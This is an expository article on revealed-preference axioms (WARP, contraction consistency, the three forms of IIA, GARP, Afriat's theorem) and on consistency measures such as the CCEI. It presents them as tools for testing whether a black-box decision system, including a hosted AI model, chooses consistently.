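# Testing from Outside Whether a Black-Box Decision System Chooses Consistently

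## What does it mean for a black box to choose consistently?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose internal workings are hidden. A shopper is a black box to the shop, a committee that votes behind closed doors is one to the public, and a commercial AI model is one to customers who reach it only over the internet. An outsider cannot inspect such a system's reasons, but can test whether it chooses consistently by offering it options, recording what it picks, and comparing the record with conditions that every consistent chooser meets. Economists call these conditions axioms of rational choice and have studied them since the 1930s, mostly under the heading of revealed preference.

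Here, "consistent" describes only how choices fit together, not whether they are good. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the example of a person who always chooses whatever causes her the most pain, and who is perfectly rational in the economists' sense because her choices are consistent.

### What a tester controls and records

The system chooses from a finite set of options. A menu is the set of options that the tester offers in one choice, and for now the system must pick exactly one of them. A choice function assigns to every menu one option from that menu. In the usual notation, c({a,b}) = a means that the system picks a when the menu holds a and b. The choice function covers every possible menu, including those nobody has offered. A query is one question put to the system, and each query shows the tester only one piece of the choice function.

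Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, compare a chooser seen in this way to a robot that takes in a description of a choice problem and outputs one element. The comparison is apt, but a record of only the menu and the pick omits the conditions under which the system chose. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, include those conditions. They suggest that if the same menu under the same conditions leads to two different picks, the description of the situation is incomplete because it omits something about the surroundings or the chooser's internal state.

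The order of the options could easily be such an omission. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of candidates A and B in an alphabetical pile and picks A. An observer might conclude that this person prefers A, when the person takes the top file regardless of its contents. A tester who records the order and then reverses the pile can tell these two explanations apart.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial AI model that accepts a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, in steps of 0.01. They controlled the text and the wording, number and order of the options, and they fixed the model version on every call. Even so, when they sent the same two-option question three times, the three replies were not all identical for 39.5% of the texts.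 Strictly speaking, such a system has a set of probabilities for each menu rather than a choice function, and it needs its own axiom, which is given below. The definitions are easier to follow for a system that always gives the same answer to the same menu.

### Transitivity, contraction consistency and the weak axiom

A ranking orders the options from best to worst, with no ties. A choice function is rationalizable if, under one fixed ranking, the system always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The ban on ties matters because, as Osborne and Rubinstein note, if ties were allowed and any joint-best option counted as a correct pick, a ranking that held all options equal would explain every possible record, so no system could fail the test.

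Every ranking is transitive, meaning that if a stands above b and b stands above c, then a stands above c. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, describe transitivity as perhaps the most fundamental requirement of coherence. It applies to comparisons, but a tester observes picks. The simplest way to get comparisons from picks is to offer the options two at a time and read a pick of a from {a,b} as "a above b". A system then violates transitivity if it picks a from {a,b}, b from {b,c} and c from {a,c}, because these picks form a cycle and no ranking contains one.

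Contraction consistency requires that if the system picks an option from a menu, it still picks that option after the tester removes some of the others. *Extending rational choice behavior* (Cantone, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2017) traces the condition to Chernoff. It is often called Chernoff's axiom or, after the economist Amartya Sen, Sen's property alpha. The smallest violation takes two queries, with the system picking a from {a,b} but switching to b when the tester adds c to the menu.

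Rubinstein and Salant point out that, in practice, such a violation can make the outcome depend on how the tester offers the options. This system picks b when the tester offers a, b and c at once. But suppose the tester first offers c alone, to take or leave, and offers a and b only if the system declines. If it declines c, it ends up with a, even though the options are the same.

An inconsistent system need not be erratic. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a voter who arranges candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. From candidates numbered 1 to 5 the voter picks 3, and from {3,4,5} the voter picks 4. This violates contraction consistency because 3 was still available, yet anyone who knew the rule could predict every vote.

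The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, applies to any two menus that share a pair of options. If the system picks a from a menu that also contains b, it must never pick b from a menu that contains a. The violation above also violates WARP, because the system picks a from {a,b} but b from {a,b,c}. With only three options and one pick per menu, every violation of WARP also violates contraction consistency. Two different pairs have at most one option in common, so the conflicting picks must come from a pair and the full menu.

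With a fourth option, a partial record can violate WARP without violating contraction consistency. Suppose the system picks a from {a,b,c} and b from {a,b,d}. These picks violate WARP, but contraction consistency doesn't apply to them because neither menu contains the other. If the tester then offers {a,b}, either pick will contradict one of the two earlier answers and so violate contraction consistency. Once the tester has the answers to all menus, the two axioms are therefore equivalent for a system that makes one pick from each.

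Contraction consistency and WARP are not equivalent for a system that may name several acceptable options. Suppose it accepts both a and b from {a,b} but only a from {a,b,c}. Contraction consistency holds, because a is still acceptable in the smaller menu. WARP fails, because the system accepts both a and b in one menu but rejects b in favour of a in the other. Cantone and colleagues describe an expansion condition, due to Sen, that rules this out. If a system accepts two options from a menu, then in any menu formed by adding options it must accept both or reject both. WARP is equivalent to contraction consistency and this condition together.

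### From contraction consistency to a ranking

If the system makes one pick from every menu, its picks fit a ranking exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency, even though the condition mentions no ranking and compares only two menus at a time. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits this result to Sen in 1971. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, take it as the natural starting point for an observer who knows what someone chose from every menu but not what the choices are about.

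One direction is quick. If the system always picks the highest-ranked option available, then removing lower-ranked options cannot change the pick.

For the other direction, Osborne and Rubinstein build the ranking from the choices themselves. The system first chooses from all the options, and its pick goes first on a list. That option is then removed, the system chooses from the rest, and the new pick goes second. This continues until no options remain. To see that the list explains every other choice as well, let M be any menu and let m be the member of M that comes earliest on the list. When the system picked m, the menu consisted of m and everything later on the list, so it contained all of M. By contraction consistency, the system must still pick m when that menu is cut down to M. It therefore picks the highest-ranked member of M.

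If a system choosing among three options picks a from {a,b,c} and b from {b,c}, the only ranking that could explain both choices is a first, b second and c third. The system must then also pick a from the two remaining menus, {a,b} and {a,c}. If it picks anything else from either menu, no ranking explains all its choices.

If a system satisfies contraction consistency, its pairwise choices are transitive. If they formed a cycle, then whichever option the system picked from {a,b,c}, it would fail to pick that option from one of the pairs, which would violate contraction consistency. Transitive pairwise choices do not guarantee contraction consistency, as a count of the three-option case shows. The menus with a real choice are three pairs and one triple, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein report that only six of them are rationalizable. There is one for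 each of the six ways to rank three options, since different rankings produce different choice functions.

| Picks from the three pairs | Pick from {a,b,c} | Number of choice functions | Rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a cycle | Any option | 2 × 3 = 6 | No |
| Fit a ranking | Not the top of that ranking | 6 × 2 = 12 | No |
| Fit a ranking | The top of that ranking | 6 × 1 = 6 | Yes |

A tester who offers only pairs therefore catches six of the 18 inconsistent choice functions and misses the other 12. Even passing a complete test is weak evidence of consistency with three options, because a system that chose uniformly at random from each menu would produce a rationalizable choice function one time in four. With four options, there are 20,736 choice functions and 24 rankings, so a random system would pass only one time in 864.

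The equivalence also depends on the record including every menu. Cantone and colleagues give the simplest example of how missing menus can hide a problem. Three options are offered only in pairs, and the choices form a cycle. Contraction consistency holds trivially because no pair contains another, and so does WARP. But adding any choice from the full menu of three would violate contraction consistency.

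### Three axioms under one name

Rubinstein and Salant, like Kalai and colleagues, call contraction consistency "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA. But two other axioms have the same name, and a system can pass a test of one and fail a test of another.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced the first of these in the 1950s for choosers whose answers vary. Luce's IIA requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both. Suppose a system picks a two-thirds of the time from {a,b} and b one-third of the time. When the tester adds c, it may attract any share of the picks, but the remainder must still split two to one. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would satisfy the axiom; 50%, 40% and 10% would not. Luce proved that when every option has some chance in every pair, the axiom holds exactly if each option has a fixed positive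 strength v and

P(a from menu M) = v(a) / (sum of v over all options in M).

Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 yield the first set of numbers.

Osborne and Rubinstein report a poll whose results clearly violate Luce's IIA if the crowd is treated as a single system that answers through a randomly drawn participant. About 1,300 people answered each of two questions. Offered camera A, with the better rating, and camera B, with more megapixels, 48% chose A and 52% chose B. The second question added camera C, which is worse than B on both rating and megapixels. Only 2% chose C, but A fell to 30% and B rose to 68%, so the ratio of A to B dropped from 0.92 to 0.44. These percentages are shares of a crowd, not one person's probabilities. The most common answer was B both times, so a tester who recorded only that answer would have seen no violation of contraction consistency.

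The two axioms are still related. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that a system satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when it meets two conditions. The options it picks with more than zero probability must satisfy WARP, and their probabilities must keep the same proportions when the menu shrinks. If the system always makes the same pick from a given menu, only the first condition constrains it, and Luce's axiom reduces to contraction consistency. If every option always has some chance of being picked, the first condition holds automatically and only the second needs testing. That test needs menus of at least three options because, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* observes, any choice probabilities on pairs alone satisfy the axiom.

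This version of IIA matters commercially because companies that use a model such as Jev compare its probabilities across calls and act when one passes a threshold. Rajput and colleagues point out that these uses assume an option's probability does not depend on the other options on the list. They set out to test one part of that assumption, Luce's IIA.

The last of the three axioms concerns groups. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that take each member's ranking and return a ranking for the group. Under Arrow's IIA, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three voters. At first their rankings, best option first, are ABC, BCA and CAB. Then they change their minds about B, and the rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. The first voter still prefers A to C,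 and the other two still prefer C to A, so a rule that satisfies the axiom must rank A and C the same way both times.

Majority voting on each pair meets this requirement, since C beats A by two votes to one in both cases. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Under the first set of rankings, all three options tie with three points. Under the second, C has three points and A has two. Changes in where voters rank B have moved C ahead of A, so the Borda count fails Arrow's IIA.

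These results on Arrow's test don't settle whether the rules satisfy the other axioms. Majority voting passes Arrow's test but violates transitivity, because on the first set of rankings it puts A over B, B over C and C over A. The Borda count fails Arrow's test, but a committee could use it once on the second set of rankings, get the order B, C, A, and satisfy contraction consistency on every menu by always choosing the highest-ranked option available. The tester changes the menu to check contraction consistency and Luce's IIA, but keeps the options fixed and changes the members' rankings to check Arrow's IIA.

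Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow, who motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. The natural reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, is that one option drops out while everyone's preferences stay the same. Arrow's condition does not address such a change of menu, and scholars still disagree about whether he mixed up two conditions. Luce added to the confusion by calling the probabilistic axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation of K. J. Arrow's famed principle". A report that a system "violates IIA" means little until the reader knows what the tester varied and whether the record holds single picks or probabilities.

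### Origins

Bossert and Suzumura trace the subject to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rebuild the theory of the consumer while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His data were prices, incomes and the baskets of goods people bought. The original weak axiom says that if someone buys one basket when they could afford another, they never buy the second at other prices when they could afford the first.

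Samuelson suspected that the weak axiom was not enough, because it compares only two baskets at a time and a contradiction can involve a longer chain. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length and showed that it then guarantees a utility function that explains the purchases, although the project had set out to do without utility. Later work showed that the longer chains add to the test only when there are three or more goods. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the usual condition in tests of budget choices today, comes from this line of work.

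In 1959, Arrow set budgets aside and assumed that the observer sees choices from every finite menu. The weak axiom and the chain conditions are then equivalent. Sen showed in 1971 that this equivalence holds as long as the observed menus include all those with two or three options. A tester of a real system usually has an arbitrary collection of menus, for which the equivalence is not guaranteed. Suzumura showed in the 1970s that a ranking, with ties allowed, can explain the choices from such a collection exactly when they satisfy Houthakker's chain condition.

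## How is a finite record of choices checked against an axiom?

After 50 queries, a tester has 50 menus and the system's pick from each, which is usually a tiny part of the choice function. The tester wants to know whether any ranking of the options fits all the picks. Trying every ranking is impractical, because even ten options have 3,628,800 of them. A much quicker method is to treat each pick as a set of comparisons between pairs of options, join the comparisons into chains, and look for a chain that returns to its starting point.

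### Arrows and cycles on menus

For each query, the tester draws an arrow from the option the system picked to every other option on the menu. Economists read an arrow from a to b as "a is revealed preferred to b", which means only that the system picked a when b was also available. If a ranking explains the record, every arrow must point from a higher-ranked option to a lower-ranked one. The arrows in a cycle cannot all do this, so a single cycle rules out every ranking.

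Suppose the record holds four picks from five options.

| Menu | Pick | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | a | a to b, a to c |
| {b,d} | b | b to d |
| {c,d,e} | d | d to c, d to e |
| {a,e} | e | e to a |

The arrows from a to b, b to d, d to e and e to a form a cycle, so no ranking explains the record. Tests of WARP and contraction consistency would not have detected this, because no two of the four menus share more than one option.

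If the system had picked option a from the last menu, there would be no cycle, and a record without cycles always has a ranking that explains it. To build one, the tester starts with an option that has no arrow pointing to it. At least one must exist, because otherwise the tester could keep following arrows backwards and, with finitely many options, would eventually revisit one, completing a cycle. This option goes first in the ranking. The tester then deletes it, finds another such option among the rest, and repeats until none are left. With the changed pick, a comes first, b second and d third, while c and e can take the last two places in either order. Both rankings explain the record because they place every pick above the rest of its menu. The method works for any collection of menus, even an incomplete one.

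When a system may accept several options from one menu, the tester draws an arrow from each accepted option to every other option on the menu, and marks the arrow as strict if it leads to a rejected option. Richter proved in 1966 that a ranking that allows ties can explain such a record exactly when no cycle of arrows contains a strict one, as recounted in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024). The standard test for budget choices has the same form.

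### Budgets and GARP

In a budget test, the tester sets the price of each good and the amount of money to spend, and the system chooses how much of each good to buy. The menu is every bundle of goods the system could buy with that money. The system therefore chooses each purchase over infinitely many alternatives, but the tester needs to compare only the bundles that the system bought during the test.

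The tester draws an arrow from bundle x to bundle y if the system bought x when y cost no more. The arrow is strict if y cost less. This assumes that more is better. If y cost less than x, the system could have bought y plus a little extra of every good, so x must be strictly better than y. Without some such assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would explain every possible record.

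The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of arrows that contains a strict one. It allows a cycle made entirely of ties, because the system may be indifferent among the bundles in it. Houthakker's stronger condition forbids even those cycles when the bundles differ. With only two goods, GARP holds whenever no two purchases contradict each other directly, so the tester doesn't need to check longer chains.

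Suppose a system buys two goods on two occasions. At prices (1,2), it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2,4). At prices (2,1), it buys (4,2).

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10, bought |

The first purchase gives a strict arrow from (2,4) to (4,2), and the second gives a strict arrow back, so the record violates GARP. Both times, the system bought more of whichever good was more expensive, although the other bundle cost 2 less.

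### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a system maximizing a utility function must satisfy GARP. Utility can never rise along an arrow and must fall along a strict one, so a cycle with a strict arrow would make some bundle better than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. For any finite record of purchases, four statements are equivalent:

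1. Some preference relation explains the purchases, and under it every bundle has a better one close by.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers u(t), and positive numbers λ(t), that satisfy the Afriat inequalities below.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

The Afriat inequalities require, for every two observations s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

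Here u(t) is the utility of the bundle bought in observation t, and λ(t) is the value of an extra unit of money at that time. The inequality limits how much the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t to the value of the extra money s would have cost at that time.

In the example, the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

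Now suppose the system had bought the same two bundles the other way round, (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). Each purchase then costs 8 when the other bundle would have cost 10. There are no arrows between the bundles, and the inequalities hold with both us at 0 and both λs at 1. Afriat's construction turns these numbers into a utility function by taking the smallest of the limits that the observations impose:

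U(x,y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 8 and 2x + y − 8.

Both purchases have utility 0. At prices (1,2), x + 2y − 8 is at most 0 for any bundle that costs 8 or less, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than (4,2). The same argument applies to (2,4) at prices (2,1).

The hard part of the proof is finding the numbers u and λ when GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the observations into levels, with the most preferred bundles on top. They give the top level a utility u of 0 and a λ of 1 and work downwards. At each new level they first set u low enough to satisfy the limits from the levels above, then set λ high enough that the new limits do not contradict the utilities already assigned. They use GARP only once, to show that no bundle is strictly revealed preferred to another on the same level.

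Whether the record passes or fails, the tester can publish a proof that an outsider can verify without repeating the search. The proof is the cycle if the record fails, and the us and λs (or, with menus, the ranking) if it passes.

### What a finite record cannot refute

Afriat's theorem also shows that some assumptions cannot be tested this way. A utility function is continuous if it makes no jumps, and concave if a mixture of two bundles is always worth at least the same mixture of their utilities. If any preference relation of the kind in the first statement explains the purchases, a continuous and concave utility function explains them too. So even if a system maximizes a utility function, no finite record of its choices at ordinary prices can show that the function must be discontinuous or non-concave. Andrews (2026) makes the same point in *Revealed Rationality*, that continuity axioms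 throughout decision theory have no content when the collection of options is finite.

An infinite record of choices can refute continuity. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example from Philip Reny. A system buys (1,0) at prices (1,1), when (0,1) costs the same. It then makes an infinite series of purchases at prices (1,2), each costing more than the last, so that each new bundle is strictly revealed preferred to all the earlier ones, including (1,0). The bundles approach (0,1). If utility were continuous, (0,1) would have to be better than (1,0), which contradicts the first purchase. But if the series stops at any point, a continuous utility function can still rise along the bundles and then drop before it reaches (0,1).

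Finite data can refute some assumptions that sound purely technical. Suppose a system buys (3,3) at prices (1,2) and again at prices (2,1). These choices satisfy GARP, but only a utility function with a kink at (3,3) can explain both, so two observations refute smoothness. Concavity can also become testable when prices are nonlinear, for example when each extra unit of a good costs more than the last. Quantity discounts don't make it testable.

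A single choice can refute assumptions about what the goods are. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a bet on two equally likely events, where a unit that pays out in the first event costs 2 and one that pays out in the second costs 1. A buyer takes one unit of the first. One observation cannot violate GARP, but the buyer could have spent the same money on two units of the second, which offer twice the prize at the same odds. No utility function that always favours better odds or a bigger prize can explain that purchase.

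The theorem also assumes that the system can buy any fraction of a good. If it can buy only whole units, it may fail GARP even if it maximizes utility. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer that has 3 to spend and only wants as many items as possible. At prices (3,2) it buys one of the first good, and at prices (2,3) one of the second. These choices violate GARP because the other item cost 1 less each time. But the buyer was still maximizing, since it could never have afforded two items. The failure disappears if the buyer also wants something divisible on which it can spend the change.

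### Running the check

The usual procedure for a record of n purchases has four steps:

1. Work out what every bundle would have cost at every observation's prices.
2. Draw the arrows and note which are strict.
3. Close the arrows under chains. Take each observation k in turn, and wherever arrows run from t to k and from k to s, add an arrow from t to s.
4. Look for a pair where an arrow or chain runs from t to s and a strict arrow runs directly from s back to t. GARP fails exactly when there is such a pair.

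The third step takes the most time because it considers every combination of three observations, so the work grows with the cube of n. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, avoid this step by sorting the observations into groups. Two observations belong to the same group if chains run between them in both directions. Every cycle lies inside one group, and every arrow inside a group is part of some cycle, so GARP fails exactly when a strict arrow joins two members of the same group. A standard algorithm finds the groups in time proportional to the number of arrows, which is at most about n squared. For 1,000 observations, this takes roughly a million steps instead of a billion.

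They also prove that no method can test GARP faster than in time proportional to n log n. Any program that tests GARP could also determine whether a list of n whole numbers contains a repeat, and that problem is known to take at least that long. In practice, the exact check is fast for any record a tester is likely to collect. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, describes an earlier test, from 1965, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of purchases.

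### How badly does a record fail?

A record either passes or fails the exact check, and a single violation is enough to fail it. Dean tells students in *Testing for Rationality* (2015) that real records almost always fail. Economists have therefore devised several measures of how far a record is from passing.

The most popular measure of how close a record comes to satisfying GARP is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. The tester picks a number e between 0 and 1 and draws an arrow from x to y only if y cost no more than e times what the system spent on x. Lowering e removes arrows, which makes cycles rarer. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record satisfies GARP. In the worked example, the system spent 10 both times when the other bundle cost 8, so both arrows are strict for any e above 0.8. At 0.8 they become ties,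 which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.8. A computer can find the value by repeatedly halving the range it lies in and running the GARP check each time.

Another measure, due to Houtman and Maks, is the smallest number of observations that the tester must drop before the rest pass. It is 1 in the worked example and also in the five-option record above, where dropping any of the four picks breaks the cycle. Unlike the CCEI, it needs no prices, so it suits a tester who offers menus of separate options. But it ignores the size of each violation. Dean compares two shoppers who each have 10 to spend. At prices (2,2), one buys (1,4) and the other (2,3). At prices (3,1), both buy (3,1). Both violate GARP and would pass if the tester dropped one purchase. But at the second prices, the first shopper passed up a bundle that cost 7 and the second passed up one that cost 9, so the first shopper's violation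 is larger.

The money pump index is the amount of money a trader could extract from the inconsistency. In the worked example, a trader buys (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1), paying 8 each time. The system pays 10 for each bundle at the prices where it chose that bundle, so the trader can sell it both for 20 and keep 4. In general, the tester takes what the system spent on each bundle in the cycle, subtracts what the next bundle would have cost at the same prices, and adds up the differences.

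Measures can give different results for a cycle whose links differ in strength. Dean imagines three purchases in which the system passed up a bundle that was $1 cheaper, then another that was $1 cheaper, and then one that was $10 cheaper. The money pump measure counts all $12. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) defines the minimum cost index as the lowest cost of breaking every cycle, relative to total spending. This index counts only $1, since removing one weak link is enough. The CCEI also breaks each cycle at its weakest link, but it applies the same e to every purchase, so the worst cycle sets the score for the whole record. The economist Hal Varian proposed an index that gives each purchase its own e.

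### What does a CCEI of 0.8 mean?

Researchers often read a CCEI of 0.8 as showing that a consumer wastes 20% of their income. Echenique (2021) disputes this reading in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. It suggests that the consumer could have achieved the same utility with 20% less, but "the same utility" has no ordinary meaning here because no utility function explains the choices.

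A CCEI of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the consumer could have bought the same bundles for 20% less. Echenique gives a record with this CCEI in which the consumer buys (0.4,0.8) at prices (0.5,1) and (1,0) at prices (1,0.5), spending 1 each time. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%. In the worked example, the same swap saves exactly 20%, but only because the numbers are symmetric.

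*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), by Polisson and Quah, sets out a more careful reading. A CCEI of 0.8 means that some utility function makes every purchase at least 80% efficient, meaning that the system could not have reached the same utility for less than 80% of what it spent. In the worked example, one such function is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. It gives both bundles a utility of 8, which the system could have reached by spending 8 each time instead of 10. Other functions spread the inefficiency differently. If utility is x + 2y, the first purchase is fully efficient, but the second costs 10 and gives a utility of 8, which four units of the second good would have given for 4. Whatever the function, at least one purchase is about 20% inefficient or worse. This figure describes the worst purchase and does not mean that the system wasted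 20% of its total income.

Echenique also objects to using the CCEI to decide who is more rational. Suppose Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but at the prices in Echenique's example both score 0.8. In another example, with four goods, the consumer whose spending shares change more between two periods gets a higher consistency score (about 0.5) than the one whose shares change less (about 0.42). Varian's index and the money pump index also have this second problem.

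The score also depends on the questions asked. Echenique describes a consumer with two sharply different sets of tastes who faces three goods. One pair of price lists produces a CCEI of about 0.2, while another pair, made by moving the same three prices between goods, produces no violation. Scores from different sets of budgets are therefore hard to compare. There is also no natural pass mark. Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted to choosing it for "sentimental reasons". Echenique advises reporting several measures and explaining what each leaves out, which seems right and takes little extra work.

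### Ties and Andrews's lemma

A record can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two purchases. At prices (2,1), the system spends 12 on (4,4) when (2,5) would have cost 9. At prices (1,2), it spends 12 on (2,5) when (4,4) would also have cost 12. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (4,4) over (2,5), and the second reveals that (2,5) is at least as good as (4,4), so GARP fails. For any e below 1, the second comparison no longer counts and the cycle disappears, so the CCEI is 1.

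Replacing the CCEI with a better formula would not solve the problem. If the system moves its first purchase from (4,4) along the budget line by any amount towards more of the second good, the new bundle would have cost more than 12 at the other prices, and the record satisfies GARP. Passing records can therefore be arbitrarily close to the failing one, so a measure that changes smoothly with the data must give the failing record a perfect score too. Chen and colleagues prove that no measure can both change smoothly and reserve its perfect score for records that pass. The CCEI and Varian's index change smoothly. The number of observations to drop and the money pump index detect every failure, but they can jump when a purchase changes very slightly.

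| Record | CCEI | Fewest purchases to drop | Money pump, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Dean's first shopper | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 25% |
| Dean's second shopper | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 15% |
| Echenique's 35% example | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 35% |
| Record with a tie, from Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 of 2 | 12.5% |

The economist Isaiah Andrews, who proposes using the CCEI to evaluate and train AI models, shows how a tester can avoid the problem through the choice of questions. Andrews's lemma has four conditions:

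- The tester draws each price list independently, from a continuous distribution.
- Each purchase depends only on the prices and income in its own question.
- Incomes are fixed, or the tester draws them independently of the prices.
- The system spends its whole budget every time.

Then, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when the record satisfies GARP.

The proof depends on exact ties being rare. A tie requires a bundle from one question to cost exactly the budget of another. For a given bundle and budget, only a thin slice of possible price lists would produce a tie. With two goods, that slice is a line in the plane of possible prices, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands on it with probability zero. A finite record has finitely many pairs of questions, so with probability one it has no ties. If GARP then fails, every arrow in the cycle that violates it is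 strict. Let r be the largest ratio, among the arrows in that cycle, of the cost of the passed-up bundle to the amount spent. Since r is below 1, the cycle remains for every e above r, so the CCEI is at most r.

The conditions are easy to break in practice. Round-number prices, like those in the worked example, do not come from a continuous distribution, and Echenique cites evidence that failures hidden by ties are less rare than one might think. If a system can see its earlier purchases, they may influence the next one, which breaks the second condition. It is safest to run the exact GARP check alongside the CCEI, and computing the CCEI requires that check anyway.

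### Which checks are computationally hard?

GARP and the CCEI are fast to check, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the record. But several closely related questions are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any one of them would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of them is weak separability, which holds, for example, when a system's ranking of different foods is unaffected by how much clothing it has. The amounts of food then affect overall utility only through a single "food score" that doesn't depend on the clothing. Afriat-style inequalities exist for this property, but they are nonlinear. Smeulders reports proofs that checking for weak separability is NP-hard, and that without the assumption of concavity it remains so even with only nine goods. The stronger assumption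 that overall utility is the sum of a food utility and a clothing utility is easier to check, because the inequalities become linear again and a computer can solve them quickly.

Measuring a failure can also be much harder than detecting it. Finding the fewest observations to drop and computing Varian's index are both NP-hard. Smeulders shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an answer within a fixed multiple of the right one. For the money pump, the most and least severe cycles are easy to find, but computing the mean or median severity over all cycles is NP-hard, because a record can contain enormously many cycles.

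A tester with an inconsistent record of menu choices might instead follow Kalai and colleagues and ask how many rankings it would take to explain the record, if each pick only has to follow one of them. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that finding the smallest number is hard in the same sense when the record may cover any collection of menus. The problem is easier, relative to the size of the record, when the record has one pick from every possible menu, but with 20 options that takes more than a million picks.

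These results concern the worst case, and real records are often easier to check. *How Consistent are your Choice Data?* (Dean and Martin, 2009) uses data from an experiment in which 93 people each made 50 budget choices. The original researchers had been unable to compute the fewest choices to drop for six of the people. If the answer is nine, trying every smaller set first takes more than 655 million checks. Dean and Martin instead listed the cycles and looked for the smallest set of choices that breaks them all, which is a form of the "set covering" problem, for which good software exists. The hardest of the six cases took less than a quarter of a second. This speed let them repeat the calculation for 25,000 simulated people choosing at random, a comparison that helps a tester judge how demanding the questions were.

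## Can a property be tested without working out the whole rule?

The checks in the previous section only establish whether a ranking fits the recorded picks. The same ranking might not fit the system's picks from menus the tester hasn't offered, and 20 options make 1,048,555 possible menus of two or more. The number of menus a tester must offer depends on what the tester knows in advance and how exact the answer has to be.

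| Task | What the tester knows in advance | What the tester wants | Menus, with 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | The system follows some ranking | The ranking | 19, or at least 62 if all are pairs |
| Certifying | Nothing | To know for certain whether one ranking explains every choice | 1,048,554 |
| Testing | Nothing | To tell systems that follow a ranking from systems that depart from every ranking on at least 1% of menus | 124 are enough |
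| Learning | The system follows some ranking | A rule that predicts at least 99% of the choices | 7 are enough |

The figure for testing allows a one-in-three chance of missing a bad system.

### Computing and learning a ranking

There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to rank 20 options. If the tester offers only pairs, each query has two possible answers, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining rankings possible. Sixty-one queries cannot always identify the ranking, because 2^61 is only about 2.3 × 10^18. The tester needs at least 62 to guarantee a result, and a sorting method called merge insertion never needs more than that.

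Larger menus require fewer queries. The elimination procedure from the first section, in which the tester removes each pick and offers the rest, gives the full ranking after 19 queries. No method can use fewer, because to learn the order of two neighbours in the ranking, the tester needs a menu that contains both and from which the system picks the higher one. There are 19 pairs of neighbours, and each has a different higher option, so each needs its own query.

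Learning most of the rule takes even fewer menus. After seven rounds of elimination, the tester can predict the pick from any menu that contains at least one of the seven removed options. A random menu includes each option about half the time, so at most one menu in 128 contains none of the seven, and the tester can predict more than 99% of the choices, however many options there are. A tester who cannot choose the menus needs more of them, but *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) shows that a number proportional to the number of options is enough.

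Elimination doesn't test whether a system chooses consistently. It produces a list from any system, however inconsistent, because each option leaves the menu once the system has picked it. The arrows in the record can only point from earlier picks to later ones, so the record always passes the check for cycles.

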